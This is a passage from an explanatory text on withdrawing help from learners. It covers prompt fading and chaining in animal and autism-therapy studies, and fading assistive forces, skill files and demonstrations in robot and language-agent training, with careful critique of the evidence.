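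It also shows that fading can go too fast. The dogs in the fading group still chose the wrong circle on 42 percent of test trials, and Handley and colleagues suspect that the steps were too large. They used five steps, whereas Terrace had raised the brightness in 13.

### Finding the moment of transfer

A learner that makes no errors during fading may still be relying on the prompt. In *The stages of acquisition in stimulus fading* (1976), Fields, Bruno and Keller studied when control shifts from the prompt to the new stimulus. Their pigeons already responded differently to a red key and a black one. The researchers laid a line at one angle over the red and a line at another angle over the black, gradually made the lines stronger, and then dimmed the red. On occasional probe trials, they showed the red or a line by itself.

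As the lines grew stronger, they gained no control over the pecking, because the birds could still go by the red. When the red began to fade, control moved first to the dimmer shades of red, so a bird could keep performing correctly for a while by getting better at seeing a faint prompt. A dog whose trainer points less and less could do the same, and the trainer couldn't tell, because the dog would still lie down every time.

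Probes can also speed up learning. College students similarly learned to name printed Braille patterns, which appeared over the ordinary letter names before the letters faded. Some students got probes with the Braille alone early on, and others got them only late. Those with early probes needed fewer fading steps, and most of them learned the patterns while the Braille was still being added. All the students with late probes learned only as the letters disappeared. An early probe may give a learner a reason to look at something it could otherwise ignore. The students made almost no errors when both letters and Braille were present, so the probes did not disrupt the easy trials.

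The learner can also learn something unwanted from a probe. If the teacher never rewards correct responses in probes, the learner may discover that responding to the new cue alone earns no reward. Fields (1985) studied this problem with pigeons in *Reinforcement of Probe Responses and Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Fading Procedures*.

Paul Touchette found a way to see the transfer without separate probes. In a 1971 experiment with people who had severe intellectual disabilities, he began with a color that already controlled their choices, added shapes, and made the color appear later and later after the shapes. Learners who waited for the color were still relying on it, and their first correct choices before it appeared marked the moment when the shapes gained control. This is the main advantage of time delay over a shrinking prompt, because the learner has only the new cue to go on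 during the delay, whereas a faint gesture is still present on every trial.

### A fading plan with numbers

Suppose a dog already lies down when the trainer lowers an empty hand to nine inches from the floor, and the trainer now wants it to respond to the word "down" alone. On each ordinary trial, the trainer says the word, waits three seconds, and points if the dog has not lain down. Each block has ten of these trials and two probes. In a probe, the trainer says the word with both hands behind the back, waits five seconds, and rewards the dog if it lies down.

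The trainer raises the finger by three inches after two blocks in a row with at least eight correct responses out of ten, and goes back one level after any block with fewer than six. When the dog has passed four probes running, the trainer stops pointing altogether. An invented run might look like this:

| Block | Finger stops at | Correct out of 10 | Probes passed out of 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
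| 1 | 9 inches | 10 | 0 | Repeat |
| 2 | 9 inches | 9 | 0 | Advance |
| 3 | 12 inches | 9 | 0 | Repeat |
| 4 | 12 inches | 8 | 0 | Advance |
| 5 | 15 inches | 5 | 0 | Step back |
| 6 | 12 inches | 9 | 1 | Repeat |
| 7 | 12 inches | 10 | 1 | Advance |
| 8 | 15 inches | 9 | 2 | Repeat |
| 9 | 15 inches | 10 | 2 | Stop pointing |

Through the first four blocks, this dog seems to be learning the word, but the probes show that it is still following the hand. The probes also save time at the end, because the trainer doesn't have to raise the finger all the way up.

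The criterion for advancing has to let a reliable dog through and hold back an unreliable one. If trials are independent, a dog that lies down 90 percent of the time has a 0.86 probability of getting at least eight out of ten in each of two consecutive blocks. For a dog that lies down 60 percent of the time, the probability is 0.03. A single short block is much less selective. *Effects of Antecedent and Consequence Secondary Targets on Intraverbal Teaching* (2026), a study of teaching spoken answers, at first accepted one block of four correct out of five for some of its targets. A learner who is right 60 percent of the time would pass that test about a third of the time. Later phases required 12 correct out of 15 in each of three consecutive blocks, which the same learner would manage less than once in a thousand attempts. That criterion takes at least 45 trials, so it suits the end of training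 better than every small step of a fading plan.

Four correct probes are weak evidence too, since a dog that responds to the word 60 percent of the time will get all four right 13 percent of the time. So after the trainer stops pointing, the dog should meet the two-block criterion again with the word alone. If it can't, the trainer goes back to the last gesture that worked.

### When the learner waits for the prompt

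Clinicians call it prompt dependency when a person comes to depend on a prompt. Weyman and colleagues describe a 16-year-old autistic girl, whom they call Scarlett, who hit and bit herself partly to get toys. Therapists wanted her to ask for the toys by pressing a button labeled "Toys, please" on a tablet. They prompted her by telling her to press the button and pointing at it, then delayed the prompt on the schedule described above. As the delay grew, Scarlett made fewer prompted requests, did not replace them with requests of her own, and eventually stopped asking.

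The therapists then compared four treatments in five-minute sessions, in random order. In the first, they waited without prompting. In the second, they prompted after 15 seconds, and gave Scarlett attention as well as the toys only if she had asked without help. In the third, they guided her finger to the button after 15 seconds. In the fourth, they shortened the spoken prompt from one session to the next, from "Press the button" to "Press the b", "Press", "P" and finally nothing. The table gives average rates per minute.

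| Treatment | Unprompted requests | Prompted requests | Self-injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without prompts | 0.3 | None given | 1.4 |
| Extra attention for unprompted requests | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Physical guidance after 15 seconds | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Shortened spoken prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When the therapists then removed all prompts, Scarlett kept asking at a high rate. They briefly went back to giving her toys when she injured herself, and the self-injury returned. It fell to zero when they stopped, and she kept asking.

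Scarlett overcame her dependence on the prompt, but the experiment can't show which treatment was responsible. All four treatments taught the same button press, so anything she learned in one session could carry over to the next, even though the therapists wore differently colored shirts to keep the treatments apart. When the therapists waited without prompting, she made no requests at first and many later, perhaps because of what she had learned under the other treatments. The shortened prompt may have done poorly because the therapists moved to the next version after one session, however she had responded. Her self-injury, which had almost disappeared while she was being prompted, came back during the comparison.

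An earlier experiment by Gorgan and Kodak, which Weyman and colleagues summarize, compared three of these treatments in three people who depended on prompts. Waiting worked best for the first person, and extra reward for unprompted responses worked best for the second. For the third, waiting and shortened prompts worked equally well. Clinicians could reasonably take these results as a reason to fit the treatment to the person, although with one comparison per person, chance differences between the tasks could have produced the same pattern.

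### What small studies leave open

Most evidence on prompting people comes from experiments of this kind, in which researchers measure one person many times before and after a change. The design can show convincingly that a treatment changed that person's behavior, particularly when the behavior reverses with the treatment, as Scarlett's self-injury did. It provides little evidence about how many other people would benefit.

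Repeating the experiment with more people strengthens the evidence. Barall and Shillingsburg saw unaided pointing increase in nine children only after teaching began, and most of them had pointed rarely or never in earlier sessions. But the cases came from one clinic's records, there was no untreated group, and Barall and Shillingsburg acknowledge that their results could be considered a series of simple before-and-after comparisons. The children's language scores did not predict who would learn. Four weeks later, most of the nine still pointed reliably, but one girl had fallen to 60 percent for nearby objects and between 20 and 40 percent for distant ones.

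Many autistic people object to both the aims of such training and the evidence for it. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organization run by autistic people, opposes applied behavior analysis, the field to which both of these studies belong. Critics argue that it rewards children for complying with adults and for looking less autistic, and that a child who learns to accept being moved by others may find it harder to refuse unwanted touch. Some details of the two studies support these criticisms. Before the teaching began, a child who made a wish clear by reaching for a toy or leading an adult's hand to it got nothing, because only an extended index finger counted. Scarlett's therapists, with her parents' agreement, tried physical guidance partly because they expected her to press the button to avoid being touched.

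Researchers in the field reply partly by defending their goals. Barall and Shillingsburg argue that other people understand pointing more reliably than private gestures, and that pointing predicts later language. Researchers also seek the child's assent, meaning signs of willingness from someone who cannot give legal consent. In Barall and Shillingsburg's study, a session did not start without assent. If a child withdrew it, the adult offered a break of up to five minutes and ended the session if the child was still unwilling. All 12 children assented at the start of every session, and one child withdrew assent during one session.

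That record is hard to interpret. The children were receiving about three and a half hours of behavioral therapy a day, four or five days a week, so some may have assented because they were used to going along with adults. Assent checks let a child stop a session, but the adults still decide what the child should learn.

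## Withdrawing forces, hints and written instructions from machines

A therapist who fades a prompt can adjust the plan after watching a few trials, but an engineer usually has to write the rule for removing help in advance, and a training program then follows it over thousands of attempts. The rule sets what the program measures, how much help it removes at a time, and whether it can restore help.

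### One percent at a time

The force that helps Yoneda and colleagues' robot do a backflip starts at 175 newtons on each front shoulder, in total about twice the weight of the 18-kilogram robot, and acts from 1.0 to 1.1 seconds into each attempt. The training program multiplies it by a factor α, which depends on i, the number of reductions so far:

α_i = max(0, 1 − 0.01 × i)

The program trains at one level until the success rate passes 60 percent, then lowers the force on each shoulder by 1.75 newtons. After 100 reductions the force is gone. An attempt succeeds if the robot turns to within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of a full circle and its body is within 10 centimeters of standing height. The program never raises the force. If the success rate falls after a reduction, training continues at the new level until the rate recovers.

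The steps are small because the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how far one update can change the policy. A policy that can flip with 100 newtons on each shoulder needs only a slight adjustment to flip with 98.

Yoneda and colleagues tried three tasks, with ten training runs for each condition. The robot learned to jump with or without the force, but about twice as fast with it. It learned the backflip and a sideways flip only with the force.

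They had chosen the forces by physical intuition, so they also tested how exact the choice had to be for the backflip. Forces from 140 to 210 newtons on each shoulder worked, while 100 and 250 failed. The robot still learned when they applied the force to the thighs or calves, but not when they halved its duration. Force multiplied by time may be what matters, since on each side of the body it was between 14 and 21 newton-seconds in the settings that worked, and 8.75, 10 and 25 in those that failed. A teacher therefore needs only a rough idea of the right push, but one that is too weak or too strong can prevent learning.

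### A clock that outlasts the force

The robot's policy cannot sense the helping force directly. Without further information, a robot crouching at half a second and a robot crouching at one second would have the same inputs, although only the second is about to get a lift. Yoneda and colleagues therefore gave the policy a clock, scaled to stay between 0 and 1:

τ = t³ / (1 + t³)

Here t is the time in seconds since the attempt began. The clock reads 0.11 at half a second, 0.50 when the force starts, 0.57 when it stops, and 0.89 at two seconds.

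The force is removed during training, but the clock remains an input to the final policy, which runs on the physical robot. This is not scaffold dependence, because the clock is still there when the robot works alone. However, the clock could be a spurious cue, since the policy may have learned to take off when it reads about 0.5, whether or not the robot is in a good position to do so. Like the dog tested only on its mat, such a policy would pass every test that starts the clock in the usual way.

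Yoneda and colleagues report no test without the clock. An engineer could check how much the robot relies on it by starting the clock late, or by pushing the robot just before takeoff to see whether it waits until it has recovered its balance. Some reliance on the clock would be harmless in a robot that always flips one second after a command, but not in one that has to choose when to flip.

The policy that trains with the force also has inputs that the physical robot lacks, including its exact height and angle of rotation. Yoneda and colleagues fade the force over a hundred steps, but they remove these inputs all at once by training a second policy to copy the first policy's actions using only the onboard sensors and the clock.

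### Tying help to performance

Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, trained robots to imitate movements from motion capture, ordinary video and animation. For difficult movements, the simulator pushes and turns the robot's torso toward where it should be. The program sets the strength of this help separately for each segment of the movement, which lasts up to four seconds:

β = 1 − s / 0.80, but never below 0 or above 0.60

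Here s is a running average, from 0 to 1, of how closely the robot has followed the movement in that segment, and β is the share of the calculated force that the simulator applies. When s is 0.2, the formula gives a β of 0.75, which the cap reduces to 0.60. The robot gets half of the calculated force when s is 0.4, a quarter when it is 0.6, and none when it is 0.8.

This rule can restore help, because β rises again if the robot's tracking gets worse. The program sets β according to the segment in which an attempt begins and keeps it constant until the attempt ends, so attempts that begin at a backflip can get more help than those that begin at the run-up. The cap means the robot always has to do part of the work, which should keep it from adapting too closely to a world with the wrong physics. But the help reaches zero only if the score reaches 0.80, so a robot stuck at 0.7 would get an eighth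 of the calculated force until training ended.

Sleiman and colleagues trained a single simulated policy on 15 movements, with and without the help. Without it, the policy took about 20 hours to reach the success rate it reached in 10 hours with it. The help mattered most for movements such as a cartwheel into a backflip, where a policy early in training fails almost at once if unaided. For simpler movements, the researchers could often reduce or omit the help. Policies trained with this method performed cartwheels and backflips on physical robots with no outside force.

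A success score shows how well the robot is doing, but not how much it is relying on the help. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FootQuery*, measured both in a humanoid robot learning to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. An imaginary spring holds up its pelvis, and a cap limits the spring's force. The program moves to a lower cap if two conditions hold over 32 attempts:

- The robot stays up in at least half of them.
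- In about nine attempts out of ten, the average force that the spring would have supplied without a cap is less than 80 percent of the next cap.

If the robot stays up in fewer than a quarter of the attempts, the program restores the previous cap. Measuring the force before the cap applies matters because otherwise a robot that leaned all its weight on the spring would seem to need no more force than the cap allowed.

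Once the cap falls to 70 newtons, about a fifth of the robot's weight, or after 72,000 training steps at the latest, it follows a fixed timetable regardless of how well the robot is doing. Over the next 168,000 steps, the cap shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)^1.5, where p is the fraction of those steps completed. It reaches 35 percent of its starting value at the halfway point and 12.5 percent at three quarters. The robot also loses reward for using the support.

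The evidence that this support improves the final policy is mixed. The policy trained with support reached a 50 percent success rate 1,500 to 2,000 rounds earlier than the one trained without it, but the gap narrowed later. On 15-centimeter stairs, the supported policy succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the other. The supported policy did better on the highest stairs and platforms and the widest gaps. Dong and colleagues do not give the number of trials or the variation between training runs, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

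In *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second policy chooses the assistive force, up to a limit. The limit shrinks by 20 percent whenever the second policy uses less than half of it, and keeps shrinking once the robot has learned the skill. The rule is also meant to raise the limit when the force exceeds it by half, but as written this can't happen, because the force can't exceed the limit. The program randomly switches off parts of the force with 20 percent probability, so that the robot regularly practices with less help. It starts rewarding low force only after the robot has reached 80 percent of its target, probably because an earlier reward would train the second policy not to help. In a dancing task, the force took longer to disappear without the random switching.

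Physical help for simulated walkers is much older than these systems. In 1995, van de Panne and Lamouret applied torques to keep one upright. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) used sideways and forward forces and compared two ways of withdrawing them. In the first, the program searched for the largest reduction that still left the walker with 60 percent of its original reward. In the second, the program followed a set path to zero, moving along it only when the walker could stay up for six seconds and earn 70 percent of its original reward. It also weakened the help every three seconds within each attempt. The second method needed about half as much data, possibly because the walker practiced with several levels of help in one attempt.

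### Skills on a shrinking budget

A force changes what happens to a robot's body, but most of these policies don't receive the force as an input. A written instruction is part of a language model's input, so the model can learn to do one thing when the instruction is present and something else when it is missing. The model can therefore become dependent on the instruction more easily.

Developers often give such instructions, called skills, to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Skills are short text files of advice. A skill for heating food, for example, may include the advice to pick up the exact object named in the task before going to the microwave. Agents usually get their skills every time they work, but *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used them only during training. One of its tests was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does six kinds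 of household chores, such as cleaning, heating or cooling an object and putting it somewhere.

Training has three stages, in which the agent may have up to six skill files, then three, then none. Every ten training steps, the program tests the agent on a separate set of tasks for each file and calculates the file's benefit:

benefit = success rate with skills − success rate without skills

It drops any file with no positive benefit, ranks the rest, and keeps as many of the best as the budget allows. The benefit was small at first because the agent had not yet learned to use the files. It then rose, and later fell back toward zero as the agent learned to manage without them.

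Lu and colleagues also trained the same small model, with three billion adjustable numbers, on other schedules. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld in percent.

| Files allowed in each stage | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 6, 3, 0, with files chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Not given | 78.9 |

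When tested with the skill files, an agent that kept all six throughout training did as well as the agent whose files were withdrawn. Without the files, it did worse than an agent that had never had any. A developer who tested only with the files would have missed this weakness. On heating tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 95.2 percent with the files to 25.8 percent without them.

The five-stage schedule did much worse than the three-stage one, so the results do not show that slower fading is better. One possible reason is that the agent had less time to practice without skills. If both runs lasted the full 180 steps, it had 36 such steps with five stages and 60 with three. The difference could also be due to chance, since the table gives single scores with no margin of error. Random selection of files did worst of all, even though its budget also fell to zero, so removing help on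 schedule does not guarantee that the agent has learned to work without it.

No experiment compares gradual with abrupt removal by giving the agent all six files for 120 steps and none for the last 60. The robot experiments mostly compare fading help with no help at all, so they do not make this comparison either.

On WebShop, a simulated online store, the fully trained agent completed 66.4 percent of purchases without skills and 64.1 percent with them. The gap is only three purchases out of 128 test tasks, so the skills probably no longer made much difference.

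### Giving more credit for unaided success

In SKILL0, the agent makes all its attempts at a task in a given training step under the same conditions. The program measures how much the skills help, but uses this only to decide which files to keep. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference in performance with and without the skill to adjust the training itself. For each task, the agent makes some attempts with the skill and some without. The program compares each attempt with others made under the same conditions, then adds a correction that favors the attempts without the skill.

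Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, four with the skill and four without. Three attempts succeed with the skill and one succeeds without it. The average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the skill is worth 0.5. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.43 in both groups. At full strength, the correction then adds 0.5 to every attempt without the skill and subtracts 0.5 from every attempt with it.

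| Attempt | Compared with its own group | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the skill | +1.73 | +2.23 |
| Success with the skill | +0.58 | +0.08 |
| Failure without the skill | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| Failure with the skill | −1.73 | −2.23 |

The program multiplies the result by 0.4 and adds it to an ordinary advantage that compares all the attempts together. As the agent gets better at working alone, the gap closes and the correction shrinks to zero. The program also reduces the share of attempts that use the skill, and permanently removes a skill that has stopped helping.

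The separate comparison may matter more than the correction. Before the correction, an unaided success already counts three times as much as an aided one because it is rarer in its own group. The correction adds the same amount to failures as to successes. In the basic form of training, adding a constant to every attempt from the same input has no effect on average, since the model cannot make all its possible outputs more likely at once. But Lin and colleagues found that success leveled off near 85 percent with a weaker correction, so the correction may still matter in practice, where training departs from the basic form.

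Without skills, the agent succeeded on an average of 90.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks over five runs. The success rate fell to 87.3 percent without paired attempts, and to 88.4 percent when the program compared all attempts with a shared average. Keeping the share of attempts with skills fixed at half lowered the success rate by only 0.8 points. This suggests regular practice without the skill matters more than exactly how fast the program removes it.

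Lin and colleagues report 85.9 percent for SKILL0 on the same test, but Lu and colleagues had reported 89.8 percent for a related model of the same size. On WebShop, SKILLC's 74.0 percent is no better than the 74.2 percent Lu and colleagues reported. SKILLC also did worse than SKILL0 on the simplest chores, putting one object somewhere, at 88.5 percent against 100. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the program withdrawing some skills too early, because the agent was already doing so well that the skills' benefit was hard to measure.

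The same comparison raises the question of whether temporary skills are worth the trouble. GiGPO, which uses no skills but assigns credit to individual steps more precisely, reached 90.8 percent on ALFWorld and 72.8 on WebShop. The best method that let the agent keep its skills reached 97.5 and 82.9. A developer who can supply skills permanently may have little reason to remove them, except that they lengthen every input and the agent may sometimes get the wrong ones.

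### Copying guided behavior

A policy can also learn from skills without having them in its input. In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a skill, that the student lacks, and training moves the student's choices toward the teacher's. This resembles the way Yoneda and colleagues remove their policy's extra inputs. Because the teacher and the student write in the same style, self-distillation also avoids a problem that *POPE* encountered when its model copied human solutions.

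Lin and colleagues' results include several methods of this kind. Copying alone scored only 32.8 percent on ALFWorld and 2.3 percent on WebShop. Adding a reward for completing tasks raised the scores to 80.4 and 76.5 percent. The best combination, called SDAR, reached 85.9 and 82.8 percent. Its WebShop score is well above SKILLC's and almost level with that of the best agent that kept its skills. Copying seems to need reward as well, perhaps because a teacher that has read good advice can still act badly, and the student then copies its mistakes.

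### Choosing when to reduce the help

A program can reduce help on a fixed schedule, once the learner succeeds often enough, or once the help stops making a difference. These rules require different measurements and fail in different ways.

| Rule | What the program must measure | Sign of failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | Nothing | Success drops after a reduction and has not recovered by the next one | Pause, or restore the last level |
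| Success threshold | Success with the current help | The help stops shrinking while success stays just below the threshold | Smaller steps, or a lower threshold |
| Measured benefit | Success with and without the help | The benefit is near zero, but success is low both ways | Keep the help and train longer |

A timetable takes little effort and guarantees that the help ends. It suits a developer who has trained similar learners before and knows how long they take. Baidu uses a timetable for partial solutions, and FootQuery uses one for its last phase, which starts only after the robot has passed several tests or run out of time.

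A success threshold adapts to a slow learner, but it measures success with help, which can be misleading. The agent that always had its skill files would have passed any reasonable threshold. The risk is smaller for Yoneda and colleagues' robot, because succeeding with 1 percent of the force is very close to succeeding with none. It is greater when the last step is large, such as from three skill files to none.

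Measuring the benefit comes closest to answering the teacher's question, but the measurement is noisy. If SKILL0's 1,000 test tasks are split evenly among six files, each file has about 167. At a success rate near 80 percent, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a small benefit can easily look like none. SKILLC averages over several tests for this reason. A benefit near zero can also mean that the agent has learned the skill, that it has not yet learned to use the advice, or that it can't do the task either way. The program should therefore also check the success rate without help.

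There is little direct evidence on which rule works best. Success fell by 1.7 points when Lin and colleagues replaced their adaptive control with a fixed setting, and by 3.3 points when they removed paired attempts. The model in *POPE* learned to work alone although its hints never got shorter, probably because half of its practice was unaided. Regular unaided practice also shows, throughout training, how well a model does without help.

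This approach needs a learner that sometimes succeeds alone. An agent that solves 20 percent of its tasks without a skill can learn from unaided attempts, but a robot that has never completed a backflip would just keep falling over. For that robot, gradually weakening the assisting force is more useful, at least until it lands its first flips with almost no help.

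## Teaching a sequence step by step

Many tasks consist of steps that must be done in order, and the teacher can choose which steps to do and which to leave to the learner. For example, a child might learn to make a peanut butter sandwich in five steps: take out two slices of bread, open the jar, scoop up some peanut butter with a knife, spread it on one slice, and press the other slice on top.

In forward chaining, the child first learns to take out the bread. The teacher rewards this and makes the rest of the sandwich. Once the child does it reliably, the child has to take out the bread and open the jar to earn the reward, and the teacher keeps adding steps until the child does all five. In backward chaining, the teacher does the first four steps and the child only presses the slices together. When the child can do that, the teacher stops one step earlier and the child does the last two.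 In whole-task chaining, the child tries all five steps every time, and the teacher helps wherever the child gets stuck.

In backward chaining, every lesson ends with the child finishing a sandwich and eating it. A teacher who uses forward chaining has to supply some other reward, such as praise, because putting two slices of bread on a plate is not very rewarding in itself.

### How a finished step becomes a reward

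A slice covered in peanut butter is the cue for pressing the other slice on top. For a child who has often eaten a sandwich soon after seeing such a slice, it is also a reward for having spread the peanut butter, in the same way that a click becomes a reward for a dog. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, describe this with two equations:

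Δv(S, B) = α_v × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

Δw(S) = α_w × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here S is the learner's situation, B is what the learner does, and S′ is the situation that follows. A situation has a built-in value u, such as the taste of food, and a value w that it has gained by coming before something good. The learner estimates the value of doing B in S as v. After each experience, v and w move part of the way toward the total value of what came next, at speeds set by α_v and α_w. Without w, the equations could explain how a child learns to press the slices together, but not how the child learns to spread, because no food directly follows spreading.

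Suppose eating the sandwich is worth 10, nothing else has built-in value, and both α's are 0.5. Three times, the child starts from a spread slice, finishes the sandwich and eats it. The value w of a spread slice rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The teacher now hands over the knife one step earlier. The first time the child spreads the peanut butter, the estimate v for spreading rises from 0 to about 4.4, before the child eats the sandwich.

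The model also needs a rule for choosing what to do:

Pr(B in S) = e^(β × v(S, B)) / Σ e^(β × v(S, B′))

The sum covers everything the learner could do in that situation, and β sets how strongly the learner favors the option with the highest estimate. If the child has four options with estimates of 0, the child picks each a quarter of the time. If β is 0.5, raising the estimate for spreading to 4.4 makes the child choose spreading about three quarters of the time. The model is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training machines.

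### A thousand guesses or twenty

Backward chaining reduces the number of attempts needed to learn to make the sandwich, as it did for the ten-step task. If the child has four options at each of the five steps, only one option per step is right, and any mistake ruins the sandwich, blind guessing takes 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts on average. Backward chaining takes about 20, four for each step.

This calculation assumes that the child guesses independently each time, and so may repeat a mistake, and that the child remembers each link after one success. A child who never repeated a mistake would need about 512 attempts without chaining and 12 or 13 with it. Forgetting has a larger effect on the total with chaining, which rises from 20 to about 25 if the child does each learned link correctly 90 percent of the time and learns only from attempts that end in a sandwich. At 50 percent, it rises to 124.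 So it helps to practice each link well before adding another.

Forward chaining also needs about 20 tries, so by this calculation neither direction is faster. Enquist and colleagues calculate that with either method, learning time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and they cite experiments in which monkeys and pigeons learned by forward chaining at roughly that rate. In one experiment, however, only five of seven pigeons learned a four-step sequence.

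Animals sometimes get similar help without a teacher. A squirrel that finds a hazelnut with a cracked shell can learn to pry it open before it has learned to crack one. If the animal starts at a random point in the sequence each time, learning time grows with the square of the sequence's length. This is slower than learning with a good teacher but far faster than always starting from the beginning.

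### Forward against backward in people

Backward chaining owes some of its reputation to animal research. Johnson and Senter noted in 1965 that this research had led people to recommend the method for human learners too. Experiments with people do not show a general advantage.

In *An Assessment of the Efficiency of and Child Preference for Forward and Backward Chaining*, Slocum and Tiger (2011) taught four children short "dances" that combined movements such as clapping and touching the nose. The children were 10 to 12 years old and attended a school for children with developmental and learning disabilities. Each child learned two dances of each length, one by forward chaining and one by backward chaining, and moved to the next step after three correct trials in a row. The table shows the number of trials to mastery, with forward chaining first and backward chaining second.

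| Child | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 32 / 20 | 52 / 39 | 78 / 78 | 155 / 147 |
| Daniel | 20 / 11 | 37 / 34 | 57 / 60 | 119 / 128 |
| Katie | 14 / 14 | 30 / 29 | 70 / 88 | 120 / 155 |
| Bella | 18 / 21 | 40 / 45 | 84 / 94 | 170 / 175 |

Forward chaining took fewer trials in eight comparisons and backward chaining in six, with two ties. Over all the dances, the children needed 1,096 trials with forward chaining and 1,138 with backward chaining, a difference of less than 4 percent. The method that worked better for a child on the short dances was not reliably the better one on the longest, so a teacher could not use a quick test to choose. When the children could pick a method, three switched back and forth. Another child, Paul, kept picking forward chaining, apparently because it had already earned him a toy.

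The procedure may have hidden a real difference between the two methods. In both, the teacher physically guided the child through the steps the child had not yet learned, so every trial gave some practice in the whole dance.

Other results are mixed. In one earlier experiment that Slocum and Tiger review, undergraduates learned to press six buttons in order faster and with fewer errors by forward chaining than by backward chaining. In another, the two methods worked about equally well for 22 adults with intellectual disabilities who learned to assemble a bicycle brake, a meat grinder and a carburetor.

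Forward chaining clearly worked better than backward chaining for teaching weightlifting. Moore and Quintero (2019), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Chaining in Teaching Olympic Weightlifting*, taught four adults the clean, which brings the bar to the shoulders, and the snatch, which brings it overhead. Each person was taught one lift forward, from the floor up, and the other backward, starting with the final squat and a bar on a rack. All four mastered the forward lift in 7 to 17 sessions. On the backward lift, they averaged between 23 and 44 percent of steps correct. When the trainer switched that lift to forward chaining, they mastered it in another 5 to 9 sessions.

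The test somewhat favored forward chaining. Every session ended with a full lift from the floor, and the backward order left the start of the lift until last. But both lifts begin the same way, so participants were practicing that start in their other lift. Moore and Quintero suggest that the task explains the difference. A dancer who forgets to touch her nose can still clap at the right time, but a lifter who starts badly cannot correct the lift later. A bar on a rack also lacks the momentum and feel of a bar already moving upward.

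Practicing the whole task can work better than learning it one step at a time. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, McDonnell and McFarland (1988) taught four high-school students with severe intellectual disabilities to do laundry. The students did better when they practiced the whole task, with extra help on the hard parts, than with forward chaining. *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills* describes research that may explain when this happens. Teaching parts separately helps when each part is hard but the parts are only loosely connected, while whole-task practice helps when the parts are easy but hard to coordinate.

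Neither forward nor backward chaining is better overall, and the task is a better guide to choosing between them than the learner is. Forward chaining makes sense if a bad start spoils everything after it. Slocum and Tiger suggest that backward chaining may suit a task like making a sandwich, where finishing brings its own reward, but they did not test this.

### Leaving steps out of worked examples

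Mathematics teachers face a similar choice when they show students a complete solution and then leave out steps for them to fill in. They can start by leaving out the last step or the first. Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues (2014), in *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, review conflicting results. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill reported that leaving out the last step first took less time, while Moreno and colleagues found that novices learned most when the first step was left out first.

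Renkl and colleagues found that the order mattered less than which steps students filled in themselves. Students working on probability learned the rules they had to fill in, such as the multiplication rule, wherever those rules came in the solution. A teacher should therefore decide which steps most need practice before choosing an order. Kuldas and colleagues tentatively recommend the backward order for novices and the forward order for more advanced students, but novices in Moreno's study did better with the forward order.

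### Starting machines near the goal

The machine version of backward chaining starts the learner close to the goal and moves the start farther back as the learner improves. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) used it in simulation for tasks such as sliding a ring onto a peg. A robot arm that earns a reward only when the ring is in place almost never earns one by chance. Rewarding it for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg doesn't work either, because the robot learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first.

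Their program needs only one example of the finished state. It puts the ring on the peg, makes short random movements to find nearby positions, and trains the policy from those. It then keeps the positions from which the policy sometimes succeeds:

R_min < R(π, s) < R_max

R(π, s) is the probability that policy π reaches the goal from position s. The policy learns most from starting positions where success is possible but not certain, and the same is true of groups of attempts in GRPO. Random movements from these positions lead to new ones, many of them slightly harder. The program also returns to some old starting positions so that the policy does not forget them.

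The method requires a program that can put the robot into any position, and a task that random movements can partly undo. A robot could not learn to crack an egg this way, because no random movement will put the egg back together. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) argues that resetting a robot to any chosen position is unrealistic outside a simulator. Its method is closer to forward chaining, because the robot practices reaching successive points along a recorded demonstration.

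More recent programs often move the starting point back along a demonstration, toward its beginning. In *DiscoDemo* (2026), the starting point moves back once the robot has succeeded in nine of its last ten attempts from the current one. When the robot can complete the task from the beginning of half of the 20 demonstrations, all training switches to the task's ordinary starting positions. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a separate pace for each version of a task and can move the starting point closer to the goal again after failures.

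### PrefixRL

Resetting a language model is easy, because a program can give it any partial solution as input. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called PrefixRL. The researchers chose 1,000 mathematics problems that their main model, a version of Llama, had failed in all 512 attempts. They let the model keep trying until it had found one correct solution to each problem, then made three prefixes from each solution by cutting it at random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length. The model trained on the 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals. Training adjusted only what the model wrote after a prefix and did not teach it to copy the prefix.

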